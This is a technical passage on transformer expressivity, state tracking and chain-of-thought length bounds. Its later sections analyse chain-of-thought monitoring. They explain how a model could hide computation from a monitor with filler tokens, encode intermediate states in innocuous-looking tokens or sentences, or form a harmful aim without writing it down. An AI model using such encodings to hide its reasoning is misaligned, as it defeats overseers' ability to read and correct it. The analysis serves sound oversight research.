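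If d is smaller than m, the tokens' vectors have to overlap. For example, with two entries and three tokens, a could be (1, 0), b (0, 1) and c (0.7, 0.7), so every a and b would add to the apparent count of c. If m is at least 2d, the histogram method's error is at least of the order of √n on some inputs, whichever vectors the model uses.

Another method avoids the overlap by making the last token attend only to copies of itself. With c copies, each gets a weight of 1/c, so the layer can return 1/c, and d only has to exceed log m. The feed-forward network must then turn 1/c back into c. This gets harder as counts grow, because 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the network's width must grow in proportion to n. Their analysis leaves out layer normalisation, which Merrill and Sabharwal use to avoid the inversion, because the vector (1, 1/c) points in the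 same direction as (c, 1).

Finding the count of the most frequent token is harder still. Suppose the first half of the input lists one set of tokens and the second half lists another, with no repeats within a half. The highest count is 2 if the sets share a token and 1 if they don't, so the model has to compare the two sets in full. In a one-layer model, all information about the first half must pass through the attention heads, so the number of heads times d times the bits per number must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of m and n.

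For deeper models, Yehudai and colleagues argue that some token vectors must be close together. If m vectors of length at most R have d entries each, two of them must lie within 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1) of each other. A network with modest weights then gives nearly the same count for both tokens, even when the true counts are far apart. But this argument reveals little about real language models, whose vectors have thousands of entries. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is informative only if d is below about 17. Above that, the bound exceeds 2R, which is already the furthest apart any two of the vectors can be.

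Vocabulary size did affect small trained models. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with a vector width d of 16, 32 or 64. The error rose as the vocabulary outgrew d, until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Wider vectors, more layers and more heads delayed the decline. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens also failed as soon as the sequences got longer. Lack of depth cannot explain that failure, because counting in a longer sequence takes no more layers.

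### Sensitivity

One layer can compute parity for strings up to any chosen length. Uniform attention counts the ones, and the feed-forward network stores whether each possible count is odd or even. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 40-bit strings in which about half the bits were ones. The models did well on similar strings, but their accuracy fell on strings of the same length with an unusual number of ones. They had apparently memorised the answers for common counts. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed by hand a transformer that computes parity, but found that training could not reach their solution.

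*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this difficulty through sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function on a given string is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length n. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity's average sensitivity is n, the highest possible. For majority vote, a single flip changes the output only when the vote is close.

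| Function | Average sensitivity, 5 bits | Average sensitivity, 1,001 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 5 | 1,001 |
| Majority vote | 1.875 | about 25 |
| Value of the first bit | 1 | 1 |

In a long input, a typical bit gets an attention weight of about 1/n, so flipping it barely changes the average that attention returns. To compute parity, the model has to magnify that tiny difference until it reverses the output. Large weights can do this. So can layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries: when the entries are almost equal, the division greatly enlarges the differences between them. Hahn and Rofin proved that

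C · E[Blowup²] ≥ asₙ(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

where asₙ(f) is the average sensitivity of the function f, H is the number of heads, C increases with the size of the weights, and Blowup measures the total magnification by layer normalisation. E stands for the average over all inputs. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, so longer inputs require larger weights or more magnification. For majority vote, it doesn't grow.

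Strong magnification is fragile, because small changes to the weights disturb the near-equality it depends on. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a wide enough transformer computes parity, even tiny random changes to its weights raise its mean squared error on very long inputs to nearly 1 or more. When the correct answers are +1 and −1, a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1. Correct solutions are therefore isolated points, surrounded by weights that give useless answers. Training tends to settle in broad regions of low error, so it is unlikely to land on such a point. A model very close to one still fails on long enough inputs.

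In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, Hahn and Rofin found that the damage from small random changes grew steadily with length for parity but stayed orders of magnitude smaller for majority vote and the first bit. Their theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs, so we can't use it to predict the length at which a given model will fail. It also covers only transformers without a mask on later tokens, and it describes the error around a solution, not the path training takes.

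The cup game is like parity in this respect, because changing any one permutation in a sequence always changes the result. Writing intermediate results removes the problem for both tasks. If a model writes the running parity after each bit, each new value depends on only two bits, however long the input is.

### C-RASP

Sensitivity does not explain every failure. If a program often overwrites a variable, the variable's current value usually depends on only a few recent lines, so the average sensitivity is low. Yet transformers trained on short programs of this kind often make mistakes on longer ones. Whether a task can be written in C-RASP ("counting RASP"), a small programming language, predicts this failure and many others.

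A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values. To check whether brackets balance, for example, a program can

1. count the opening brackets up to each position,
2. count the closing brackets up to each position,
3. mark every position where the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones, and
4. accept the string if it has no marked positions and the two totals are equal at the end.

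Nothing in the program depends on the length of the string. C-RASP can also express majority vote, but it cannot compute parity or find the last value written to a variable. The last write can be any distance back, whereas C-RASP's counts treat all earlier positions alike or, in an extended version, look back a fixed distance or pick out positions in a repeating pattern.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) connected C-RASP to training through an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner picks the simplest transformer that is correct on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. Simpler here means fewer layers and heads, lower precision, smaller weights and less attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for every sufficiently large n the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs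 of up to n tokens. This works because the simplicity requirement keeps the number of possible algorithms finite and each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so eventually only correct ones remain.

Real training uses only a sample of the inputs and may not find the simplest solution, and the theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be. For tasks outside C-RASP, *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) argues that a transformer needs more parameters or larger weights as the input grows, so a learner biased toward simple solutions will probably fail on longer inputs. Finding the last write is one example. The one-layer method of Liu and colleagues gives later positions higher scores, but the difference between neighbouring positions is a small fraction of the range, and that fraction shrinks as the sequence grows. Their construction therefore uses larger weights for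 longer sequences, so that softmax still singles out the latest write.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training transformers on 17 regular languages, with strings of up to 50 symbols in training and up to 150 in testing. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to longer strings only for the 13 languages with C-RASP programs.

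*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) gives an exact test of which regular languages C-RASP can express. C-RASP can recognise strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not the similar strings made of "ab" and "aabb". In the first language, every block that starts with b has exactly one more b, so running totals are enough to detect any mistake. In the second, a block that starts with a may or may not have another a, and totals from earlier blocks can mask a mistake in the current one. For example, "abaababb" is invalid, but its totals match those of the valid string "aabbaabb". Transformers that Yang and colleagues trained on the two languages also differed sharply in length generalization.

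They then trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 125 regular languages and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages in C-RASP and fell sharply soon after length 50 for the others. For each language, the researchers tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs that were fully correct at the training lengths, and plotted the best. The results therefore show what training can achieve under favourable conditions rather than what it usually achieves.

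Among tasks with finitely many states, C-RASP without position information covers all those at the write-once level of the state-tracking hierarchy and some at the overwriting level, but none that require increments or swaps. It may still overestimate what transformers can do on very long inputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that transformers failed to generalise even at the write-once level, in tests that support sequences of up to 64,000 updates.

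The guarantee also depends on how the model represents position. Huang and colleagues cover models with no position encodings or with a learned vector for each position, but do not settle whether the guarantee holds for the rotary encodings common in current language models. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C\*-RASP with a similar guarantee, again for an idealised learner. The learner models in this line of work can also let the vocabulary grow during training, which matters for tasks that keep introducing new names or symbols.

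### When depth is the cause

These results make it possible to compare the layers that a task needs with the difficulty of learning it.

| Task | Layers that suffice for 64,000 tokens | Average sensitivity | In C-RASP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | Moderate | Yes |
| Last value written | 1 | Low if writes are frequent | No |
| Parity | 1, with a very wide feed-forward network | Highest possible | No |
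| Five cups | 16 to 69, depending on the construction | Highest possible | No |

When a model with dozens of layers loses the current value of a variable, miscounts, or gets parity wrong on a long input, lack of depth is not the cause. Precision and width may contribute, but the main cause must be training. The same is true of the 40-layer model that loses track of five cups after fifty swaps, because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction can track that many swaps with only 29 layers. For several thousand swaps, their construction needs more than 40 layers, so lack of depth could plausibly be part of the explanation. In a model with only a few layers, lack of depth can fully explain failures on much shorter inputs.

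Depth matters more when the combined effect of many updates has no short description. A thousand swaps of five cups can be summarized as one list of five digits. But if each step can change a large memory in a way that depends on its contents, a description of the combined effect may be as long as the list of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal name evaluating a general logic circuit as a problem that even a transformer with logarithmically many layers cannot solve, unless every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm also has a very fast parallel one (NC = P). Such problems may have no shortcut for training to find.

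How often the training data shows the correct state also affects how well transformers learn to track it. Liu and colleagues gave models the correct state at only some positions during training. As they revealed fewer states, transformers became worse at tracking S5, while a recurrent network remained accurate. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained language model that was trained further on traces of 64 commands that permute variables. The model tracked the variables' values less well when the traces showed them less often. The number of layers was the same throughout, so the difference came from the data.

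Better data, different position encodings or a different training method could therefore fix some tracking failures without adding layers. None of these will help if a model has too few layers to track the state by any method. It then needs more sequential steps, which it can get, for example, by writing down its intermediate results.

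## Proofs of how much written reasoning is needed

Suppose a model tracks 100 swaps of the five cups by writing the arrangement after each one, with a separate token for each of the 120 possible arrangements. At each step, an attention head fetches the next swap, and the feed-forward network combines it with the previous arrangement using a table of 1,200 entries, one for each pairing of an arrangement with one of the ten possible swaps. A few layers can do this. Over 100 tokens, a 40-layer model can run up to 4,000 layer-steps in sequence, compared with 40 in a single pass.

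*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing down an intermediate result as resetting the depth, because the next pass can use all its layers to build on that result.

### What each length of chain allows

Merrill and Sabharwal (*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, 2023) and Li and colleagues showed how the computational power of a fixed-depth transformer grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering.

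| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every finite-state tracking task, including five cups |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a directed network has a path between two given points |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

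A chain of log n tokens adds so little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. For 1,024 swaps, log₂ n is 10, and a chain of ten bits has only 1,024 possible values. For each chain, the circuit checks whether every bit is the one the model would write after the bits before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. The checks run in parallel, so the depth stays constant. With 120 possible symbols per token instead of two, there are about n^6.9 possible chains, which is still polynomial, although it comes to 6 × 10²⁰ chains for 1,024 swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the number of tokens needed for five cups must therefore grow faster than log n.

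For longer chains, Li and colleagues let each token record the output of one gate in a circuit. The position encoding stores the gate's type and which two earlier results it takes as inputs. A chain of T tokens can thus evaluate any circuit with T gates, whatever its depth, but each circuit needs its own position encodings. Merrill and Sabharwal instead use the same transformer for every input length. It simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one token per step. Each token records what the machine writes and how it moves along its memory tape. To read a memory cell, the transformer adds up the past moves and looks back for the latest write to that cell. The construction assumes averaging hard attention and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. With unlimited chain length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, according to the survey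 *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track permutations in writing. How well the model handles sequences longer than those it trained on depends on the updates. On a clock, exactly one update leads from any given hour to any other, and the model stays accurate on much longer sequences. In the cup game, 24 different permutations move the ball from position 1 to position 3. This ambiguity spreads the model's attention over irrelevant parts of the text, and the model stays accurate only up to a constant multiple of the training length. It can go further if it trains repeatedly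 on its own solutions, doubling the length each time.

### The shortest possible chain

For oversight, the minimum length of the written reasoning matters more than what a long chain makes possible. A model that can track the cups in 100 readable lines might also do it in five, or in none. The bound from circuit classes is far below the length the obvious method uses. For 64,000 swaps, log₂ n is about 16, while that method writes 64,000 tokens.

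One way to narrow the gap is to compare chains with ordinary computation. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a Turing machine can simulate a chain of t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, so a problem that takes n⁴ steps needs a chain of roughly n² tokens. But Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues point out in *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2026) that such arguments rarely give useful bounds, because almost no specific problem has been proven to take that long.

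*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves much stronger bounds without relying on a conjecture. The proofs assume hard attention, which means each head reads only one position.

| Task | Tokens required | Tokens that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | Proportional to n | Proportional to n |
| Five cups, n swaps | Proportional to n | Proportional to n |
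| Middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers | Proportional to n | Proportional to n log n, for the whole product |
| Median of n numbers | Proportional to n | Proportional to n |
| Path between two points in a directed network without cycles, with E links and V points | Proportional to E log V | Proportional to E log V |

The entry for five cups follows from a general result about finite-state machines. A transformer with hard attention needs no chain of thought if the machine's task is in AC0, and otherwise needs one whose length is proportional to the input's length.

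Even when each attention head looks at only one position, the whole input can influence which position that is, so taking in n bits does not always require many tokens. For example, a single head can check whether n bits are all ones by searching for a zero, without a chain of thought.

No such trick works for parity. The proof extends Hahn's adversary argument from a single pass to a whole chain. Once the adversary has fixed a small share of the input bits, every vector depends on at most c of the rest, where c does not grow with n. The adversary then goes through the chain token by token, fixing at most c·H·L more bits for each, where H is the number of heads per layer and L is the number of layers. This determines the entire chain. If the chain is short compared with n, the answer is then determined while most of the input bits are still free. But the parity of a string is not determined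 until every bit is fixed, so the chain cannot be that short.

A number of tokens proportional to n can still be small. A model with 40 layers and 32 heads per layer has an H·L of 1,280. Even if c were only 1, the minimum from this argument would be only about 50 tokens for 64,000 bits, and a larger c lowers it. With the pairwise method, 40 layers can compose about 256 swaps in one pass, so such a model could in principle write one arrangement for every 256 swaps, or about 250 tokens for 64,000 swaps. An 80-layer model could in principle handle all 64,000 swaps without writing anything. Small trained models had to write much more often. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded only if they wrote at least about every third running result.

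Tomlinson and colleagues study a different bottleneck, which is how much information can pass from one part of the text to another. In their model, called BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle), one can draw a line anywhere in the text. To produce the next token, the part to the right of the line may use a short summary of the part to the left and look up a few of its tokens. The size of the summary and the number of lookups stay the same for every input length. Under these limits, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input for three tasks:

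- deciding a majority vote
- checking whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number
- finding out whether a network has a path between two points

Other tasks are hard for a single BAPO step but need only a short chain. If each entry in a list points to another entry, following k pointers takes k tokens, however long the list is.

The majority vote needs a long chain because a summary of constant size cannot hold the count. Constant size is a severe assumption, since a count of up to 64,000 takes only 16 bits and a real model's vectors have thousands of entries. Tracking five cups, however, needs no chain in BAPO. A seven-bit summary can hold the composition of all the swaps to the left of the line, and BAPO does not limit the depth of the computation that produces the summary.

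The minimum thus depends heavily on which simplified transformer one studies.

| Task | Hard attention | BAPO | Averaging hard attention, log precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Proportional to n | None | None |
| Majority vote | Proportional to n | At least proportional to n | None |
| Five cups | Proportional to n | None | More than log n, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

The hard-attention entry for majority vote follows from the same adversary argument, because fixing a tenth of the bits never determines the majority. Real transformers use softmax attention and match none of the three columns exactly. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic attention allows much shorter chains that training can find. Their bounds apply to the worst input of each length, so shorter chains could be enough for many other inputs.

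### Filler tokens

A filler token has the same content whatever the model has computed, so it cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first. The model can process all its filler tokens in one forward pass, alongside the input, so they add parallel computation but do not increase the number of sequential steps.

Width is useful for searches, such as checking whether a list of 100 numbers contains three that add up to zero. With 10,000 filler tokens, the model can assign one to each pair of numbers. At token 4,217, for example, it checks whether any third number brings the sum of those at positions 42 and 17 to zero. The model does this at all the tokens in parallel, and a final step checks whether any of them found a match.

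Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, generalised this idea. They write a problem as a logical formula about positions in the input and give each combination of positions its own filler token, so a formula with k variables takes n^k tokens for an input of length n. Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, averaging hard attention and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Without filler, TC0 was only an upper limit. If the model can also repeat a block of layers a number of times proportional to log n, it solves exactly the problems in TC1, which are those solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows with log n and include the five-cups problem.

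*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that most architectural details do not affect these results, but numerical precision does. With a fixed number of bits per number, the limit drops from TC0 to AC0, so such a model cannot compute parity with any polynomial number of filler tokens. Amiri and colleagues reached the same conclusion for hard attention, where a chain made only of dots would have to grow faster than any power of n to compute parity, but n tokens with content are enough.

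The restriction applies to every transformer, regardless of its training. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that if filler replaces a model's finished chain of reasoning before it answers, its accuracy cannot exceed that of the best constant-depth circuit for the task. For long random sequences of the 60 even permutations of five objects, the maximum accuracy is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. The maximum can be this low only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

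A model could therefore use filler to hide a wide search from a reader, but not a long sequence of dependent steps. A monitor that sees 10,000 dots learns nothing about the 10,000 pairs that the model compared. The proofs do not show that ordinary training teaches a model to use filler this way, and early attempts to make the technique practical had mixed results.

### Internalized chains of thought

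Developers can also train a model to stop writing steps it used to write. Implicit chain of thought, a method introduced by Yuntian Deng and colleagues, starts training with full written reasoning and gradually removes it, so the model learns to do the same work in its layers. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that a version of this method works.

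The task is a harder form of parity. The input has n bits, but only a secret set of k of them counts, and the model must learn from examples which ones. With four secret bits, the written chain gives the parity of the first two, the parity of the other two, and the parity of those two results. In general, the chain forms a tree with log₂ k levels, and the transformer has one layer for each level.

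In the first stage of training, the model receives the whole chain, and its first layer learns to compute the lowest level. The second stage replaces that level with zeros. The first layer computes the missing results internally, and the second layer learns to combine them. After log₂ k stages, the model gives the answer in a single pass. In an experiment with 30 bits, 16 of them secret, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy.

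Without the intermediate results, gradient-based training would need far too many examples to do better than a trivial guess. The model needed the chain of thought to learn the task, but not to perform it after training. A model writing out its steps is therefore weak evidence that it needs them to perform the task.

The proof does not show that training can overcome fixed depth. The model needs another layer each time k doubles, and it keeps k − 1 padded positions where the chain used to be. Parity is also in TC0, so a single pass could already compute it in principle. The training is also far from ordinary, since only the attention weights change and the researchers set the other components by hand. These components include gates that assign each level of the tree to a layer, following the structure of the solution, which a developer would not normally know.

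He and colleagues prove that a model cannot fully internalize its reasoning on tasks that exceed its depth. They consider a constant-depth procedure that imitates the model's chains. The model's accuracy can exceed the ceiling for constant-depth circuits by at most the distance between the real and imitated chains, measured from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), so if the imitation were perfect, the model could not exceed the ceiling at all. A model that always composes the 60 even permutations correctly beats guessing by 59/60, so on long sequences any such imitation must be at least about that far off. Therefore, no training method can shrink the chain to a fixed number of tokens without losing this accuracy.

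Training could still remove any written steps that the model can do within its layers. If a 40-layer model learned the pairwise method, it would write nothing for games of up to about 256 swaps and only occasional arrangements for longer ones.

### Necessary tokens and readable tokens

Korbak et al.'s case for monitoring requires written reasoning to be both necessary and readable. The proofs support necessity if TC0 and NC1 differ or if hard attention is a good enough approximation, but they don't support readability. He et al. state that their theorems do not require a chain to be faithful or readable.

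A bound that depends only on layers, heads and precision cannot imply that the chain is readable, because relabelling a model's tokens changes what it writes but none of those properties. For example, a model might solve the cup game by writing arrangements, using one token for each of the 120 possibilities. Each of these tokens can be swapped with one that the task doesn't otherwise use, such as the name of a plant, both in the table that turns tokens into vectors and in the one that turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Everything between the two tables stays the same. The new model gives the same answers after the same number of tokens, but it writes "fern, oak, nettle" where the old one wrote "CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA".

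The text also has to carry little information. Identifying one of 120 arrangements takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. If the question concerns only the ball, the model can write one of five positions after each swap, which takes 2.3 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits. The model could therefore divide its vocabulary into 120 groups of about 833 tokens, let each group stand for one arrangement, and choose whichever token in the group best fits an ordinary sentence. A reader might understand every word without recognizing the arrangement it encodes.

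Codes like these can sometimes be broken. Someone who knows the swaps can work out the true arrangement after each one and match it to the plant name. Once all 120 names have appeared, they have the complete key. But this only works if they know what the model is tracking. A monitor that reads an agent's transcript may have no indication that the plant names stand for anything, and has no list of correct states to compare them with.

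A chain of thought in plain English may still omit the model's aim, which is what a monitor most needs to know. A fixed-depth model must write down intermediate results when a calculation is too long for one pass. In the cup game, it has to write down the positions of the cups, but not its reason for following the ball. If a harmful aim takes only a few steps to form, the model can form it within its layers and never write it down, even while writing out a long, accurate calculation that serves it.

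Readability therefore needs a separate explanation. Models learn to write from human text, so they tend to use words in their usual sense. Whether they continue to do so depends on what later training rewards, which a bound on depth doesn't determine.

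## Experiments on small models: the depth they need and the methods they learn

The theorems establish how many layers are enough for a task, but not how many a trained network needs in practice. Merrill and colleagues measured this in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) by training networks of different depths on longer and longer sequences and recording the smallest number of layers that exceeded 90% accuracy at each length.

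### Three groups of sixty

The experiment used three groups with 60 elements each, so every task had the same number of updates to learn and differed only in the rule for composing them.

| Group | What the network tracks | Does order matter? | Circuit class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | A clock with 60 hours | No | TC0 |
| A4 × Z5 | Four cups under the 12 even permutations, plus a clock with five hours | Yes | TC0 |
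| A5 | Five cups under the 60 even permutations | Yes | NC1-complete |

An even permutation is made of an even number of swaps. At each position, the network had to output the composition of all the updates so far. The training data gave the right answer at every position, which made the task as easy to learn as possible, and always included all 3,600 pairs of elements.

A simple recurrent network needed one layer for each of the three groups, regardless of sequence length. For the two groups in which order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences grew, though S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than transformers. Merrill and colleagues also tried a modified S4 in which each input determines the whole matrix that updates the memory. One layer of this design was enough, and it can still be trained in parallel.

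If TC0 and NC1 differ, theory predicts that transformers need more depth for longer A5 sequences. It doesn't predict this for A4 × Z5, because four small counters can do the tracking at constant depth. Merrill and colleagues considered two explanations. Transformers might be unable to express the constant-depth solution, or training might fail to find it. The newer constructions for averaging hard attention favour the second explanation, since they show that an idealised transformer can run such counters. But they use eight layers per counter, so a shallow network may not have enough layers to implement them.

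### The cost in training data

As sequences grow, transformers need more training examples as well as more depth. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how many examples different networks need. The main task was adding numbers on a clock. For each clock size and sequence length, the researchers searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 training runs learned the task. The study took over 200,000 runs.

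The table gives results for a clock with five hours when the training data includes the running sum at every position. The LSTM is a recurrent network design from 1997.

| Longest sequence | Examples needed, 6-layer transformer | Examples needed, 1-layer LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 671 | 153 |
| 20 | 2 million | 80 |
| 30 | Not learned | 47 |

The LSTM needed fewer examples when the sequences were longer. It applies the same update at every position, so a sequence of 30 numbers gives it 30 chances to learn one rule. The transformer appeared to learn a largely separate solution for each length. To check this, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained one model for each length from 2 to 10, added up the examples those models needed, and divided the total by the number a single model needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means that training on one length helps with the others.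 The LSTM's ratio was well above 1 in this format, but the transformer's was never much above 1.

When the transformer wrote the running sums after the input, as a chain of thought, it needed 1,700 examples instead of 2 million to learn sequences of up to 20 numbers. But the ratio for this format was only 0.28, so learning all the lengths together took more than three times as much data as learning them separately. When the training data gave only the final answer, the transformer failed even to learn parity for strings of up to 20 bits at every amount of data tried, while the LSTM learned it from 64 examples.

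All these tests used the same range of lengths as the training data. A transformer can therefore fail at state tracking on familiar lengths simply because it was trained on too few examples.

### Python sessions

The data that language models train on rarely gives the correct state after every update, so a model has to learn from whatever the text reveals. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, by Julien Siems and colleagues, reproduces this condition by using generated Python sessions as training text. In each session, a series of commands rearranges the values of five variables, and print statements at regular intervals reveal part of the current state. To predict a printed value, the model has to know where the values have gone. The sessions never print the whole state at once, because a model could then ignore everything before that point.

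Qwen3-0.6B-Base tracked the variables less well when print statements showed their values less often. When the commands swapped two variables, accuracy fell rapidly with wider spacing between print statements, even though the spacing ranged only from one command to four. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model did not learn the task.

A print statement helps by giving the model something to learn from and by putting part of the state into the text, where the model can read it later. With frequent print statements, a model can look up a recent value and follow it through a few swaps, much as it would with a chain of thought. When print statements are rarer, the model has less to learn from and must compose longer runs of swaps within a forward pass. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

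Siems and colleagues also trained three networks from scratch, each with 18 layers and roughly 280 million parameters: a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network. Only one of the DeltaNets could reverse the sign of a stored value. Training began with sessions of 8 commands and a print statement after each, and ended with sessions of 64 commands and a print statement after every eighth. The test used 128 commands, with a print statement after every sixteenth. Only the DeltaNet that could reverse signs tracked the variables reliably.

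The reason is visible in the update rule. At each token, DeltaNet multiplies its memory by the matrix

I − b k kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1, and b is a number. The network computes both k and b from the current token. Suppose the memory holds two values, x and y, and k is (1, −1)/√2. With b = 2, the memory changes from (x, y) to (y, x), which is a swap. With b = 1, both entries become (x + y)/2, and the network can no longer tell which value was where. The original DeltaNet limits b to the range from 0 to 1, so it can blend values but not exchange them.

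In the successful network, one head in layer 12 set b close to 2 for nearly every token. When the researchers limited that head to the original range, accuracy dropped sharply. Limiting any other head in the layer made no difference.

### Recurrent layers in a larger language model

*Olmo Hybrid* uses this type of layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the design of Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size, with Gated DeltaNet layers that can reverse signs. They kept the training data and most settings close to the original and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens.

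The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. It also did better on RULER, a test of long inputs, scoring 85.0 against Olmo 3's 70.9 with 64,000 tokens of input. Part of that difference came from a newer method of adapting the model to long inputs. With the method used for Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9. On code, the hybrid did worse than Olmo 3 after the main phase of training but slightly better after a further phase. It did slightly worse on one coding test that had played no part in developing Olmo 3.

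None of these benchmarks isolates state tracking. Merrill and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains many small computational tasks, and that a more expressive model can learn more of them from the same data. This unconfirmed hypothesis would explain why a design better at composing swaps also does better on a test of knowledge.

The direct evidence on state tracking comes from the small networks described earlier, which had only four layers. The transformer's accuracy fell to 51% after four updates and 28% after eight, and from 16 updates on it was about as accurate as guessing (20%). A small hybrid made no errors at any length up to 128 updates.

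Another task combined tracking with recall. The code listed up to 128 bits and repeatedly swapped five variables that held positions in the list, and the model had to give the bit at the position stored in one of them. At the hardest setting, the transformer scored 54%, the purely recurrent network 64% and the hybrid 100%, where guessing gives 50%. The hybrid's recurrent layers can work out the position, and its attention layer can then look up the bit. Merrill and colleagues proved that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, neither component can do the task alone at every length.

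Adding recurrence does not guarantee success, though. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports 97% accuracy for a recurrent design after 256 swaps of five objects. An ordinary transformer scored 0.85%, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. But when the updates could be any permutation instead of just swaps, every model tested scored between 0.7% and 1.4%. One possible reason is that a single step is harder to learn, since there are 14,400 ways to pair an arrangement with a permutation, compared with 1,200 ways to pair one with a swap.

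The way a recurrent model is trained also matters. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a transformer that feeds its internal vectors back into later computation. A version trained one token at a time solved S5 sequences of every length up to 16, the longest in its training data. A second version learned from the internal states of the first, which let it train on all tokens in parallel. It reached 96% accuracy at length 32 and 65% at length 64. An ordinary transformer of the same size did no better than chance beyond length 8, even with eight times as much training.

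### Two learned methods for permutations

Some ordinary transformers do learn to compose long sequences of permutations, and researchers have looked inside them to see how. For *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned small language models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on 90% of a million sequences, each containing 100 permutations. The permutations rearranged three objects in some experiments and five in others, and the model had to give the arrangement after each permutation.

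The researchers used probes to read the current arrangement from the model's vectors, and predicted what the probes would show for different methods. If the model handled one permutation per layer, a probe would succeed at the same small number of additional positions with each layer. If the model composed permutations in pairs, the number of positions where the probe succeeded would double with each round. The probes' accuracy grew roughly as predicted for composing in pairs.

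A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened on the model's internal vectors. They ran the model on a sequence, then on the same sequence with a different first permutation. During the second run, they replaced the vectors at the first few positions of one layer with those from the first run and checked whether the model gave its original answer.

Each round of the pairwise method doubles the stretch of permutations that a result covers, so the number of positions that have to be restored also doubles. In a model that worked one permutation at a time, that number would grow by one per layer. The results matched the doubling pattern.

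Some of the models used a shortcut alongside the pairwise method. Every permutation is either even or odd, and the result of a sequence is odd exactly when the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations. This count does not depend on order, so a few layers can compute it for the whole sequence at once. With five objects, knowing whether the result is even or odd rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements. The models then found the right arrangement among the remaining 60 by composing the permutations in pairs.

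In models that learned the shortcut, probes could read whether the result was even or odd from early layers, well before they could read the arrangement itself. Early attention heads in these models attended mainly to the odd permutations. In one model trained on three objects, the most selective head showed this pattern at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the purely pairwise model showed it at more than 6%.

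Both methods worked up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly. In a purely pairwise model, the arrangement and its parity (even or odd) became unreliable at the same length, whereas in a model with the shortcut, the parity stayed correct for longer than the arrangement. Models without the shortcut generally handled longer sequences better. In one experiment, Li and colleagues lengthened the training sequences in stages. After training on up to 25 permutations, the purely pairwise models could already handle 50, but the models with the shortcut could not.

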